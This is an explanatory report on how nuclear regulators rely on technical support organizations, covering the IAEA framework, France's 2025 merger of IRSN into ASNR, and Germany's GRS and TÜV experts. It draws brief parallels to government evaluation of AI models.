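# Technical support organizations and national laboratories as regulator capacity, in nuclear safety and in AI evaluation

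## Regulators and the outside bodies that do technical analysis for them

A nuclear regulator is the public authority that licenses and inspects nuclear plants and writes and enforces their safety rules. Its decisions depend on calculations and experiments in fields from reactor physics to seismology, and regulators rarely do all of this work in-house. Besides their own research units, they use separate institutes, government laboratories and contractors. Governments have begun to make similar arrangements to find out what advanced AI models can do.

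A confirmatory analysis is a calculation or test, made for the regulator, that checks what a company submitted. Suppose a company wants to run a reactor at higher power. The fuel would then give off more heat after a shutdown, making a broken coolant pipe harder to cope with. The company sends the regulator a safety case, which is a written argument, supported by calculations, that the plant will stay safe after the change. In the company's simulation of the pipe break, the metal tubes around the fuel peak at 150 degrees below the permitted temperature. The regulator asks a support body to check this. Its engineers review the company's assumptions, build their own model of the accident, and find a margin of only 60 degrees.

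Sixty degrees is still a pass, but the regulator has to judge whether it passes by enough. It can approve the change, refuse it, attach conditions or send the company back for more work. The support body supplies the simulation but has no say in the decision.

*Technical and Scientific Support Organizations Providing Support to Regulatory Functions* (2018), from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which publishes international nuclear safety standards, breaks the support body's work into steps. The analysts start from the regulator's request and terms of reference, make a preliminary study of the submission and its risks, and choose methods and tools. Verification studies and calculations come next, followed by a cross-check of the results. The final report sets out the company's position and the support body's own, with a clear conclusion and any recommendations, and the records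 must let a later reader trace the reasoning. Any disagreement among the experts is also recorded, but the support body must still give the regulator a conclusion. The company has the prime responsibility for safety, and a check by someone else does not make up for an analysis that the company should have done.

### What counts as a technical support organization

The IAEA defines a technical and scientific support organization (TSO) as an organization or organizational unit that a regulator or a government has designated, or otherwise recognized, to provide the regulator with expertise and services on nuclear and radiation safety. A TSO is a department or an institute rather than individual experts, and it maintains its expertise over the long term. A professor who answers one question for a regulator is therefore not a TSO, nor is an engineering firm with a single contract. Regulators also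 use plenty of help that falls outside the definition. The IAEA's *Organization, Management and Staffing of the Regulatory Body for Safety* (2018) lists advisory committees, government laboratories, universities, other countries' regulators and recent retirees from the regulator's own staff.

An internal technical support organization is a unit of the regulator. The IAEA cites the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission and Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority as examples of this arrangement. The regulator can get an answer without a tender or contract, and the analysts already know how the regulator works. But an internal unit has no competitors, so it has to take special care to keep its knowledge current. Internal units also commonly draw on outside laboratories and universities.

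An external technical support organization (TSO) is a separate legal entity formally engaged to serve primarily the regulator. Belgium, China, Finland, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine have one. France also had one, IRSN, until the regulator absorbed it in 2025. External TSOs range from small specialist organizations to large research institutes, and some were created by statute and others by contract. *Technical and Scientific Support Organizations as an Independent Layer of Defence-in-Depth* (Uršič, Prošek and Cizelj, 2021) tabulates IAEA data on 17 TSOs as of 2015. Thirteen were external and three internal. Only one worked for profit, but seven had at least some private funding.

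Countries do not always separate technical analysis from regulatory authority. South Korean law entrusts several kinds of plant inspection to the Korea Institute of Nuclear Safety, an external TSO, so the institute does part of what is the regulator's own job elsewhere. Slovenia departs from the usual pattern in a different way, by having the company that wants a licence amendment choose and pay the TSO. The company must attach an independent safety assessment from an accredited TSO, which it usually selects by tender. The regulator had accredited 17 organizations by 2021 and treats them as equally competent. It makes the final decision, and if it has doubts it can demand a further opinion or commission one itself.

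Uršič and colleagues warn that this arrangement might compromise a TSO's independence, because the company controls the review's scope, schedule and funding. They are not neutral, since they work at the Jožef Stefan Institute, an accredited body that began to receive fewer assessments for the country's nuclear plant after a 2002 law changed the accreditation system. Their worry still seems right, because a reviewer who hopes for another contract from the company under review has a reason to be agreeable, however good its staff are. The institute tries to address this by printing the key terms of its contract with the company in each assessment, which lets readers see the problem but doesn't remove it.

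Some countries do without a designated body. Sweden has six operating reactors but no explicit TSO. Its regulator relies on its own experts, seven universities, private firms and foreign partners, according to *Setting up a National Technical and Scientific Support Organization for Nuclear Safety* (Sneve, 2024), the record of a 2023 workshop in Oslo with participants from 16 countries. The workshop concluded that no single organizational model suits every country.

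### Who answers for the decision

IAEA standards include requirements, which state what "shall" happen, and guides, which state what "should". They bind the IAEA's own operations and the projects it assists, but otherwise each country decides whether to adopt them. Requirement 20 of GSR Part 1, *Governmental, Legal and Regulatory Framework for Safety*, covers outside advice. The regulator shall obtain expert advice or services as necessary, "but this shall not relieve the regulatory body of its assigned responsibilities". If the pipe in the example breaks and the fuel overheats, an error in the institute's calculations does not excuse the regulator.

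The same standard protects the adviser from the regulator by requiring clear limits on how far a regulator may direct the work of a dedicated support organization it sets up. In its account of TSOs, the IAEA goes further and recommends that a TSO run as an independent organization that chooses its own methods and research, because advisers without scientific independence lose credibility. This is hard to reconcile with internal TSOs, which are by definition part of the regulator. For them, the IAEA asks for something weaker, a clear statement of who does the science and who makes the decisions.

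A regulator's formal responsibility means little if none of its staff can follow the analysis. The IAEA calls a regulator whose staff can follow it an "intelligent customer". It asks that the regulator have enough technical knowledge to identify a problem, judge whether outside help is appropriate, supervise the work, and understand, evaluate and use the resulting advice. This guidance is in an appendix to the IAEA's 2018 staffing guide, GSG-12, which replaced a separate volume on the subject, *Use of External Experts by the Regulatory Body* (GSG-4, 2013).

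A more practical IAEA manual, Safety Reports Series No. 125, turns this into a list of jobs for which the regulator needs qualified staff of its own. As the IAEA has it there, those staff must:

- specify the work;
- assess the bids and choose a provider;
- set the time frame;
- give the provider complete information;
- supervise the work, and review it technically where necessary;
- handle the provider's dealings with other parties;
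- evaluate the result and take the final decision.

Most of these look like contract management, and a generalist could do some of them, but the first and last require technical knowledge. In the reactor example, someone at the regulator has to ask why two simulations of the same accident differ by 90 degrees. The support body may have assumed that a pump fails, or used a more cautious model of heat transfer, or one of the two teams may have made a mistake. The person asking doesn't need to be able to write the simulation, but does need to know which of these explanations would matter and what evidence would show which one is correct.

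The manual says a regulator needs a "sufficient number" of such people but gives no figure, and the number will vary with the size of the nuclear programme and with how much work the regulator gives to outside bodies. Finding them is hard even in countries with decades of experience. Sneve reports that an international peer review of Sweden named the lack of qualified staff, at the regulator and in the country at large, as the main challenge.

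Under the staffing guide, the intelligent customer's staff who supervise outside work should also not inappropriately influence its outcome, and the outside experts should not say anything to the company that could be mistaken for an official demand. The first restriction is difficult to enforce, because a regulator that specifies a question tightly enough to get a usable answer can unintentionally partly determine that answer.

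### When the same experts also serve the industry

Nuclear expertise is scarce, and some TSOs also work for the companies that their regulator oversees. GSR Part 1 requires arrangements that prevent conflicts of interest. It allows one exception, when the only available advice comes from an organization with a potential conflict. The regulator may then take the advice, but must monitor the process and examine the advice for bias. The IAEA sets out a four-part approach for TSOs that work for both the regulator and the companies it oversees.

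1. *Not the same analyses.* A TSO that helps the regulator to review a new facility may not take part in any way in the applicant's side of the licensing.
2. *Not the same people.* An expert who has done an analysis for the regulator does not go on to do the confirmatory analysis for the company, even with different tools.
3. *Not the same equipment.* Tests for the regulator and tests for the company should run on separate apparatus.
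4. *Not the same tools, software or methods.* If the company's case depends on one simulation program, the regulator's check should use another.

The IAEA's rules against sharing analyses and people are firm. The assessment guide of the European Technical Safety Organisations Network, an association of TSOs, similarly tells members to refuse work that could lead them to assess their own, and to keep anyone who took part in a piece of work from assessing it (ETSON, 2013). For equipment and software, the IAEA only recommends separation, and only where the alternative is equally reliable and the staff have enough experience to use it. Often there is no such alternative, because a program that simulates reactor accidents takes years to develop and test against experiments. In many areas, the regulator's analysts and the industry's use the same program. The IAEA accepts this as long as, at a minimum,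 different people or teams use it independently.

Two teams using the same program can catch each other's wrong inputs and careless assumptions, but comparing their results won't reveal an error in the program's physics, because both results contain it. Uršič and colleagues make the general point in terms of defence in depth, the engineering practice of placing several independent barriers between a fault and an accident. A technical support organization's review can add a barrier to licensing, but only if it is independent of both the company's work and the regulator's. Otherwise it may do harm, since several barriers could fail together while everyone counts them as separate.

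The IAEA advises the regulator to verify that a provider keeps the unit that serves the regulator separate from any unit doing similar work for industry, and to seek another opinion if it cannot. Conflicts of interest can arise from paid services, but also from shareholdings, links to a body that promotes nuclear power, and joint research with industry.

In a small country, the regulator and the industry may have only the same few specialists to draw on. Participants at the Oslo workshop described a workable rule under which a TSO may serve both, but its staff may not work for both on the same issue. They also discussed regional TSOs shared by several countries, an idea Sneve records as attractive but probably very complex to carry out.

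### Why support bodies do research

The IAEA treats research as a core mission of TSOs. Research trains new experts and keeps experienced ones up to date. It also funds test facilities and gives the organization enough staff to handle a sudden rise in the regulator's demands. More directly, scientists who develop and test accident simulations know where the models are weak, so they can interpret a company's results without relying on the company's explanation.

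The IAEA describes a common view that gaining and maintaining expertise takes a TSO as many resources as direct support does. This view calls for some caution because the IAEA's account grew out of conferences of TSOs, which have an interest in research money. The one budget available here is roughly consistent with it. IRSN spent about 39 percent of its 2019 budget on research and about 52 percent on technical support and public service, according to figures cited by Uršič and colleagues. If the common view is roughly right, the hours a TSO spends on a regulator's questions reflect only about half the cost of having people who can answer them.

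Who pays for the research affects what it covers. The Jožef Stefan Institute gets its core funding from Slovenia's national research agency, through six-year programmes, which are renewed about 90 percent of the time, and through grants for shorter projects, which about one in ten applications wins. This keeps the institute financially independent of both the regulator and the nuclear plant, although the plant has lately co-financed some applied projects. The drawback is that, without a national strategy, the researchers choose nationally funded topics out of curiosity. Uršič and colleagues would like the regulator and the industry to steer part of this research towards their own future needs.

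### Evaluation of AI models

AI evaluation is the structured testing of an AI model's capabilities, behaviour or safeguards. Evaluators might set a model to break into a practice computer network, check whether its answers would help someone make a biological weapon, or try to get around the safeguards that should make it refuse. Testing before a model's public release is called pre-deployment evaluation. Evaluators need the developer to give them access to the model, sometimes to a version without the usual safeguards. They also need computing power, since a serious test may involve thousands of runs. For a few subjects, such as nuclear weapons, they need people with classified knowledge, because nobody else can tell whether a dangerous answer is correct. Government units such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the US Commerce Department do this work, as do national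 laboratories, private companies and university groups. Many of these bodies lack a regulator's powers to license a model, inspect its developer or stop a release, so somebody else has to act on any alarming findings.

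## France: a separate institute absorbed by the regulator in 2025

Until the end of 2024, France split nuclear oversight between a regulator and a research institute. The regulator, the Autorité de sûreté nucléaire (ASN), wrote technical rules, inspected plants and ruled on operators' requests, although the biggest authorisations, such as permission to build or dismantle a plant, also needed government approval. The Institut de radioprotection et de sûreté nucléaire (IRSN) did research and examined the technical case behind those requests, but it could not approve or refuse them. On 1 January 2025 the state merged nearly all of IRSN into the regulator, which was renamed the Autorité de sûreté nucléaire et de radioprotection (ASNR). France replaced its external technical support organization with an internal one, as Japan had done earlier.

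### The two bodies

The split developed in stages. *Rapport d'information sur l'évaluation du système dual en matière de sûreté nucléaire* (Dufour and Rome, 2023), a report to the finance committee of the National Assembly, traces it back to the Commissariat à l'énergie atomique (CEA), the state body that developed French nuclear energy and at first also checked its safety. In 1973 the state took over the checking from the CEA. In 1976 it gathered the safety experts into an institute, which it kept inside the CEA as a compromise. The Chernobyl accident and the French health scandals of the 1990s, over contaminated blood and mad cow disease, then pushed governments to also separate experts from decision-makers, on the reasoning that experts can judge more freely when they aren't responsible for the decision. IRSN became a separate institute in 2002, and ASN became an independent authority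 in 2006.

ASN had 516 people in 2022, including 58 on secondment. IRSN was far larger, with 1,725 full-time-equivalent (FTE) staff in 2021 and 1,661 in 2022. Its resources in 2022 were €276.4 million, while ASN's main budget line was €68.3 million.

Roughly a quarter of IRSN's activity was technical support for ASN. In 2022, IRSN spent €108.6 million on research and €110.3 million on technical support for all the state authorities it served. ASN's part of that support cost €82.7 million, more than ASN's own budget line, and occupied about 430 FTE, almost as many as the 445 on ASN's payroll.

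The two bodies were also less separate in practice than in law. ASN's chair sat on IRSN's board, 23 IRSN employees were on secondment to ASN, and ASN had its own experts on subjects such as pressure equipment. IRSN's commercial status also let it sell services, including licences to nuclear operators for its simulation codes, so an operator and its reviewer could run the same program.

### From request to decision

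IRSN reviewed only a minority of the files that reached ASN, though often the most complex ones. By Dufour and Rome's account of the procedure, a request to modify a reactor would have gone through these steps:

1. The operator sent its request to ASN, which opened a preparatory phase. IRSN nearly always took part in this, even when ASN's own experts could handle the rest.
2. ASN sent IRSN a formal referral with the scope of the review, the questions and a deadline, after the two had discussed a draft.
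3. IRSN appointed a lead reviewer, who made a first analysis and asked specialists for contributions. ASN and IRSN met the operator to agree on the schedule and approach.
4. IRSN's experts questioned the operator directly, in writing and on site. ASN's inspectors followed the exchange but did not step in.
5. IRSN wrote a report with draft recommendations and discussed these with the operator.
6. IRSN sent the report and its opinion to ASN, which wrote to the operator setting out what it expected.

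For complex files, IRSN presented its work to one of seven standing groups of experts before ASN sent its letter. The groups' members came from universities, foreign regulators, civil society and the operators. The group then gave ASN its own opinion and recommendations. If IRSN and the operator disagreed deeply, ASN could also ask another organization for a second assessment.

In 2022 IRSN sent ASN 489 documents under this system, 239 of them technical opinions. From 2016, ASN put the opinions on its website 15 to 30 days after receiving them, with exceptions for sensitive cases. That timing mattered for independence because an opinion could become public before ASN had settled its position. ASN would then have had to explain any departure from the opinion to readers who already knew the experts' view.

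### The merger

On 8 February 2023 the minister for the energy transition announced that IRSN's assessment and research work would move to ASN. According to Dufour and Rome, the government had not first consulted the bodies concerned or members of parliament. It proposed the move in two amendments to a bill on reviving nuclear power, but parliament rejected them. In June, Dufour and Rome advised the government to drop the idea for good.

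The plan survived through another part of parliament, the Office parlementaire d'évaluation des choix scientifiques et technologiques (OPECST), a joint office of deputies and senators that follows science and technology. The reform grew partly from a report that OPECST published in July 2023. In a hearing included in the Assemblée nationale's *Présentation du projet de règlement intérieur de l'Autorité de sûreté nucléaire* (2025), Senator Stéphane Piednoir, one of the report's two rapporteurs, recalled some of the conditions it had stressed for a merger. They included the separation of expert assessment from decisions, the publication of both, a scientific council and rules on ethics. These conditions are a fair standard for judging what followed.

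Parliament adopted the reform in April 2024. The law is dated 21 May, which left little more than seven months to prepare the merger. About 1,600 IRSN employees were to join about 500 people from ASN. Two IRSN activities went elsewhere. The CEA took over passive dosimetry, which means supplying about 1.5 million badges a year to record workers' radiation doses. The armed forces ministry took over IRSN's defence expertise, although ASNR still does some assessments for the ministry.

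### The arguments for and against

The best evidence for merging came from ASN's staff representatives, who told Dufour and Rome that working with IRSN delayed decisions on complex files. Under the framework agreement for 2022–2026, IRSN could not start reading a file until ASN had sent it a draft referral. Some IRSN specialists were in such demand that ASN occasionally skipped the consultation to meet a deadline. The workload was also about to grow, with the ten-year reviews of the 32 oldest reactors running until 2030 and new reactors on the way.

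Only the first of these bottlenecks came from having two organizations, and the revised agreement that Dufour and Rome proposed could have removed it. A merger may help with the shortage of specialists by letting one management set their priorities, but it doesn't increase the number of specialists.

The argument that the merger improved emergency response seems stronger. ASN and IRSN each had a crisis centre, and the government was supposed to receive IRSN's analysis through ASN. A national exercise exposed the limits of this arrangement, because when speed was needed the government could go directly to IRSN, which could then answer without ASN. ASNR has had a single centre since its first day. The merger delivered this benefit, but a smaller change could have done so too, since Dufour and Rome had also suggested a joint centre without a merger.

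Supporters also wanted research, assessment and regulation to reinforce one another. IRSN already combined the first two, and the merger brought the results closer to the people who use them. Dufour and Rome expected the merger to weaken this work in the short run. They thought it would disorganize both bodies for years, end the research funding that IRSN could raise from partners because of its commercial status, and make jobs less attractive when industry was already hiring. Both had an interest in the outcome because their party opposed the merger.

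The deeper objection, which IRSN's managers set out in October 2024 in the Assemblée nationale's *Audition de M. Jean-Christophe Niel* (2024), concerned who controls an assessment. Niel, IRSN's director general and a former director general of ASN, told legislators that IRSN's works council had unanimously opposed the draft decrees. Karine Herviou, his deputy in charge of nuclear safety, reported a "deep disagreement" with ASN. Working groups had quickly agreed on how to divide responsibility for assessing risks and taking decisions, but not on who would do each job. ASN wanted staff to be able to assess one day and prepare decisions the next, which IRSN's staff refused.

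Herviou's reason was that the two jobs require different judgments. If an expert finds a weakness in a running reactor, whoever prepares the decision has to consider that finding alongside the operator's proposals and the other consequences of keeping the plant open or closing it. An expert who also prepares decisions, or expects to do so soon, may start allowing for those considerations while still writing the assessment. This could happen without anyone applying pressure, and it would be hard to detect afterwards because the file would contain only the softened version.

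Niel was less categorical. He said that each country has its own model, and that the US regulator, the standard example of an integrated one, relies on outside opinions for 15 to 20 percent of its decisions, a share similar to IRSN's in France. Belgium had considered a merger and decided against it.

### How ASNR separates assessment from decision

ASNR's president, Pierre-Marie Abadie, presented the draft internal rules to OPECST on 16 January 2025, and the board adopted the rules five days later. The first draft had been poorly received. It used the word "orders" six times for requests for expert assessments, as if the people preparing decisions were customers and the experts suppliers. After staff representatives objected, Abadie's team added definitions of expert assessment and of casework (*instruction*), the examination of a file that leads to a decision. Each file has a coordinator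 for the casework and a lead for the assessment. The two discuss the referral and exchange information throughout, and a different role is responsible for validating each product. A new paragraph lets experts raise a safety concern on their own initiative.

ASNR now in principle publishes an expert opinion at the same time as the decision it supports, unless earlier publication seems more useful. Abadie argued that this makes the regulator's actions easier to follow and denied any retreat on transparency. Readers can compare the two documents side by side, but they generally see the opinion too late to press the regulator before it decides. Experts also lose the protection that a dated, public opinion gave them under the old system against quiet requests to reconsider.

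*Décision n° 2026-DC-051 de l'Autorité de sûreté nucléaire et de radioprotection* (2026) set ASNR's lasting organizational structure. The board signed it on 10 July 2026, and it took effect on 1 October. It gives ASNR two lines of management, one an ordinary hierarchy of directorates and services and the other a set of senior officials responsible for particular kinds of work. The technical director is responsible for producing and validating expert assessments. The deputy directors general for technical fields and the chief inspector are responsible for inspections, casework and decisions. A scientific director is responsible for research policy.

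The separation between preparing decisions and assessing safety varies by subject. For large power reactors, one directorate examines files and prepares decisions, using specialized assessments from two others that combine expert work with research. The two kinds of work are much closer for fuel-cycle plants, where a single service contains one office that processes files and two that assess safety, all under the same head. The radiation protection directorate also does both kinds of work. The decision that sets out this organization does not prohibit engineers from moving between the two.

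This meets the IAEA's minimum for internal support organizations, which is a clear statement of who does the science and who decides. It falls short of the separate people that IRSN's staff wanted. The technical director has real standing and now approves assessments instead of the manager who has to issue the decision. But both work under the same director general, who would probably have to resolve a disagreement between them. IRSN's director general used to send opinions to ASN from outside and shared no superior with the person who received them.

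Published opinions can help show whether the separation holds. If ASNR sometimes departs from its experts' recommendations and explains why, the experts are presumably still writing what they think. Constant agreement would be harder to interpret, because outsiders could not tell whether it came from good early discussion or self-censorship.

### The first two years

Niel warned in October 2024 of a high risk that the new authority would start out in a degraded mode. Resignations from IRSN had risen 40 percent between 2023 and 2024, but Niel found other figures more telling. Between 2019 and 2023, the number of employees with one year of service had doubled, while the group with 15 to 19 years had shrunk. Managers made up 17 percent of those resigning, more than in earlier years. Herviou added that many people had left posts at the disputed boundary between assessment and decision. Niel was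 speaking for an institute about to disappear, but he was citing personnel figures. These figures don't isolate the effect of the merger, because a reviving nuclear industry was recruiting from the same pool.

The collapse in staffing that some feared did not happen. ASNR's *Les acteurs du contrôle de la sûreté nucléaire et de la radioprotection*, a chapter of its annual report on 2025, lists 2,126 people at the end of that year, close to the roughly 2,100 that Niel had expected to transfer. Of these, 1,607 are employees under private law, as at IRSN, and 495 are public officials. But Niel's main concern was a loss of experience, which a headcount may not show.

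The reorganization took longer than the merger itself. Technical teams kept their old structures on the first day so that work could continue. *2025, une première année de fonctionnement décisive au service de nos missions* (Gupta, 2026), the director general's account of the year, describes a first half of 2025 spent mainly on working out how to reorganize the technical directorates. The principles for the reorganization followed in June 2025, and the new structure took effect 21 months after the merger. Support departments also had to combine two sets of computer systems, accounts and employment rules. The authority started work without a national budget in place for 2025. The provisional regime did not carry over IRSN's earmarked tax revenue, which left too little money for operating costs, though Abadie told OPECST that the gap was manageable and that salaries were safe.

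It is not yet clear whether decisions now come faster. ASNR's board met 48 times in 2025, issued 19 opinions and took 29 decisions, but these totals don't measure how long a file takes. The law requires ASNR to report to OPECST on the reform. The Assemblée nationale record of a 2025 hearing mentions two reports due by 1 July of that year, one on expected staff, equipment and money and one on the reform's progress. A second progress report was due a year later. Foreign regulators will review ASNR in 2027, which should be useful because most of the favourable evidence so far comes from ASNR itself.

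Some disagreements have continued since the merger. Unions representing public officials feared that their members would become a shrinking minority and asked for a guaranteed share of posts. Management refused, and the unions declined to give an opinion on the internal rules. Staff moves between ASNR and the companies it oversees are another source of tension. Gupta calls them essential for spreading technical knowledge but acknowledges that inspection has to stay impartial. An ethics commission to advise on such moves first met in December 2025. Earlier that year, the authority's ethics adviser had dealt with 91 individual cases, 21 of them about staff members' next career steps.

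Research has continued inside the regulator. In November 2026, ASNR opened facilities at Cadarache, in southern France, to study passive safety systems, which cool a reactor using natural forces such as gravity instead of powered pumps. According to World Nuclear News' *ASNR opens passive safety system testing facility* (2026), they are meant to give ASNR its own knowledge for judging innovative and small reactors. A regulator that only bought reviews from contractors would have had no obvious reason to build these facilities.

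The merged authority, ASNR, still buys some outside expertise. In 2025 it committed about €211,000 to this, including work on the lessons of building the Flamanville reactor and on non-radiological risks at Chinon. It also keeps the standing groups of experts. La Lettre's *L'ASNR cherche un appui technique sur le dossier des EPR2 de Gravelines* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the authority sought an independent firm to review the state-owned utility EDF's environmental impact study for two new reactors. The sums are tiny compared with ASNR's own budget, so nearly all of its technical capacity is now in-house.

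### Finding the money

Dufour and Rome tried to find out what France spent on nuclear safety, but nobody could give them a precise total. One reason was that people differed on whether to include military sites, radiation protection, security against sabotage, or the ministry departments that share the work.

The other reason was bookkeeping. ASN's main funding came from a budget programme for risk prevention, but three other programmes, in several ministries, paid part of its running costs from shared funds, and nobody could separate out ASN's share. IRSN drew on a research programme, a defence programme, a tax on nuclear operators that brought it about €61 million a year, and its own income from research partners and customers. Dufour and Rome reproduce a table for 2022 that lists €68.45 million for ASN and €231.84 million for IRSN, a total of €300.29 million. This total excludes the shared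 costs and IRSN's own income. They asked for a budget annex covering all of this funding, and auditors and senators had been asking for something similar since 2014.

The merger brought most of this together in a single programme, number 235, which has funded ASNR since 2025. The programme started with €359 million, including €223.7 million for staff, and ASNR expected another €25.2 million from research partners and paid services. Ordinary budget funds replaced the operators' tax. Some support costs remained in the same three shared programmes in 2025, and ASNR could not put a figure on them either. The draft budget for 2026 moved most of the costs in one of those programmes into programme 235, while reducing the total to €350.3 million.

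The rise from €300 million to €359 million does not measure growth in oversight, because the 2025 figure includes pay rises of €15.7 million and a correction of about €20 million to the starting budget, and excludes the dosimetry and defence work that moved elsewhere. The 2022 table listed IRSN's technical support for ASN at €83 million, separate from research and from work for other authorities. Programme 235 divides its money only between staff and everything else, so readers can now find the cost of the whole authority in one place, but not how much of it pays for the analysis behind its decisions.

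## Germany: a non-profit company working for federal ministries

In Germany, state ministries license and inspect nuclear plants under federal law. The federal environment ministry supervises the state ministries and can direct their decisions. For outside expertise, the states mostly use the Technische Überwachungsvereine (TÜV), technical inspection companies that also test cars and lifts. The environment ministry uses the Gesellschaft für Anlagen- und Reaktorsicherheit (GRS), a non-profit company that has been the federal government's central expert organization for nuclear safety since 1977.

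GRS is an external technical support organization, as IRSN was, but it is further removed from licensing decisions because it mainly advises the ministry that supervises the licensing authorities. It also works for the federal offices for radiation protection (BfS) and nuclear waste (BASE), and for some states, mainly on protecting plants against attack.

### Who owns GRS and who pays it

According to *Global Research for Safety*, the German environment ministry's page on the company, the federal government holds 46.15 percent of the shares, Bavaria and North Rhine-Westphalia hold 3.85 percent each, and the TÜVs hold the remaining 46.15 percent. The federal government appoints five members of the supervisory board, the TÜVs together appoint five, and the two states appoint one each. The board chooses the managing directors and must approve work programmes and financial plans.

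GRS earns its money from individual projects, of which it has more than 450 a year, according to its *Facts & figures*. Even its emergency centre, which helps the government assess nuclear accidents at any hour, is funded under a contract that ends in December 2028, according to GRS's *Jahresbericht 2025* (2026).

| Source of revenue | 2018 (probably) | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment ministry, BfS and BASE | 41.2% | 43.7% | 41.9% |
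| Economics ministry; in 2024 and 2025, the environment ministry's research funding | 35.2% | 31.5% | 31.9% |
| Research ministry | 3.8% | 5.0% | 6.3% |
| Others | 19.8% | 19.8% | 19.9% |
| Total revenue | €54.37m | €48.86m | €47.09m |

The recent figures come from GRS's annual report, *Geschäftsbericht 2025* (2026), and the oldest from its *profile 2022* (2022), which labels the same chart both 2018 and 2021. The chart probably shows 2018, because the three ministries' shares in it add up to 80.2 percent, while the annual report gives 81.4 percent for 2021. GRS's *Profil 2026* (2026) breaks down most of the last group for 2025. The federal company that builds waste repositories (BGE) brought in 6 percent, foreign clients 7 percent, and other public clients and the TÜVs a combined 7 percent.

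The shares have hardly changed, but the environment ministry has taken over nuclear safety research funding from the economics ministry. The environment ministry and its two offices now supply nearly three quarters of GRS's revenue, so a decision in one ministry can change the size of the whole company. In 2025 the ministry cut the funds available to GRS by about €6 million a year.

The company's tax status can make such a cut worse. GRS counts as non-profit only while more than half of its income comes from public grants for its own research rather than from commissioned work. In 2025, grants made up €25.0 million of its €47.1 million income. If they fell to €20 million, GRS would have to keep its other income below €20 million too, and would turn away about €2 million of work that clients wanted to pay for. A cut in research money can therefore reduce the expert support available to authorities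 even if the budget for that support is unchanged. The margin was already thin in March 2026, when research grants covered 50.7 percent of the work planned for the year.

GRS has shrunk over the past decade. It had 440 staff and revenue of €53 million in 2015, according to the Bundesumweltministerium. At the end of 2025 it had 354 employees, 292 of them scientific or technical.

### What GRS produces

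Much of GRS's research goes into simulation codes. Its main package, AC², can simulate an accident from the first fault through the melting of the core to the release of radioactive material into the environment. More than 250 institutions in over 40 countries use GRS's codes, and GRS uses them in its own expert opinions.

In a recent analysis, its engineers simulated a version of the 1979 Three Mile Island accident with two different metals around the fuel. With the usual zirconium alloy, the fuel rods heated to more than 2,200°C and melted. With an alloy of iron, chromium and aluminium, they stayed below 1,200°C and the operators could flood the core again in time. The result depends on the model and on the operators acting the same way both times, but a regulator could use this kind of analysis to judge a manufacturer's claims for a new fuel.

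GRS experts also help draft German requirements and sit on IAEA committees that write international ones. When an event at one plant holds a lesson for others, GRS writes an information notice recommending improvements. It provides the official who checks how German operators have rated their incidents on the international severity scale.

A recent opinion on two Finnish reactors, Olkiluoto 1 and 2, shows how the federal government commissions work from GRS. The reactors' operator wants to run them for longer and at higher power. Under the Espoo Convention of 1991, a country has to consult its neighbours about projects that could harm their environment, and in Germany a state authority leads the response. The federal environment ministry supports the state by commissioning an opinion from GRS, which first agrees with the state authority on the opinion's focus.

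For Olkiluoto, GRS compared the Finnish environmental report with international standards and added information from its own files and public sources about changes already made to the reactors. It found open questions about the safety margins and questioned the choice of source term, the amount and type of radioactive material that an accident is assumed to release. Estimates of the dose to people in Germany start from the source term, so if it is too low, the estimates will be too low even if the calculation is careful. Finland makes the decision on the project, but Germany can comment, and the opinion went to the state authority to help it prepare its own statement.

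GRS lists safety-relevant aspects of AI among its subjects, but the plans it describes in detail concern its own use of AI, not testing AI models for a government. It wants to use AI in every area of its work to become more efficient. It has a coordinator, AI officers in the specialist departments, a forum for sharing ideas, and binding internal guidelines.

### The TÜV experts

The closest German counterpart to IRSN's file reviews is the work that TÜV experts do for the states. When an operator wants to change or dismantle a plant, the state authority can call in experts under the Atomic Energy Act. The experts check the operator's documents, carry out or witness tests on site and write an opinion, which the authority does not have to follow.

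The authority recovers the experts' fees from the operator. Unlike in Slovenia, however, the authority selects the experts, so a German expert who wants the next contract has to satisfy the authority.

That removes the most direct conflict of interest, but the TÜVs have other customers. TÜV SÜD, one of the largest, began in 1866 as an association for inspecting steam boilers and now employs around 30,000 people. Its revenue in 2025 was €3.6 billion (*Geschäftsbericht 2025*), about 77 times that of GRS. A group that sells testing and certification across industry may hope for other business from the owner of a plant its nuclear experts are reviewing. The IAEA's rules against sharing people and analyses don't remove that incentive.

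### The TÜVs as part-owners of GRS

The TÜVs' stake in GRS creates a less obvious problem, because GRS may have to judge the work of one of its owners. For example, a TÜV expert might tell a state authority that a plan to dismantle a reactor is safe, and the federal ministry, as supervisor, might then ask GRS for a second look. The deputy chair of GRS's board heads TÜV SÜD's energy business, and two other members are managers of TÜV NORD's nuclear and energy subsidiary.

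Several safeguards limit what the TÜVs can do with this position. Public shareholders together hold 53.85 percent of the shares and seven of the twelve board seats, and a senior politician from the environment ministry chairs the board. But if one of the two states sided with the TÜVs, both the shares and the seats would split evenly. Non-profit status weakens the financial motive, and GRS's managers proposed to carry the small 2025 surplus forward to the next year. GRS pays board members only their expenses, according to its *Corporate Governance Bericht 2025* (2026).

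These safeguards would probably stop the TÜVs from steering GRS openly, but they do less to keep a GRS engineer from hesitating to criticize a part-owner's work. The environment ministry expects GRS to publish its research, which helps with this problem because outsiders can check GRS's methods. The ministry can also consult its Reactor Safety Commission, an advisory panel, although GRS experts take part in its work.

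In radioactive waste, GRS works for both BASE, which supervises the repositories, and BGE, which builds and runs them. GRS has given BGE unwelcome results at least once. BGE commissioned GRS to help check whether the 1986 safety analysis for Konrad, a former iron mine that is to hold low- and intermediate-level waste, still matched current science. The analysis assumed that a layer of limestone would hold back radioactive iodine. Newer data did not support this, and without the assumption the calculated peak concentration in groundwater near the surface was 8.25 times higher. GRS advised dropping the assumption. This is a single case, which GRS chose for its own annual report, so it is weak evidence of how GRS usually behaves.

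GRS has adopted ten written rules for work abroad. Under these rules, it refuses reviews that would conflict with its work for the federal government, and it works for operators or manufacturers only in exceptional cases and with the local regulator's permission. Some of the rules protect Germany's political credibility more than GRS's independence. For example, GRS will not contribute anything that would enable a newcomer country to start a nuclear power programme.

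### After the last reactors closed

Germany's last three power reactors, Emsland, Isar 2 and Neckarwestheim II, shut down on 15 April 2023, according to *Country Report Germany* (2025) by ISOE, an international network on radiation doses to nuclear workers. Six research reactors still run. Niedzwiedz and Schmidt (2025) count four of these with a power of two watts or less in *Managing the safety of research reactors*.

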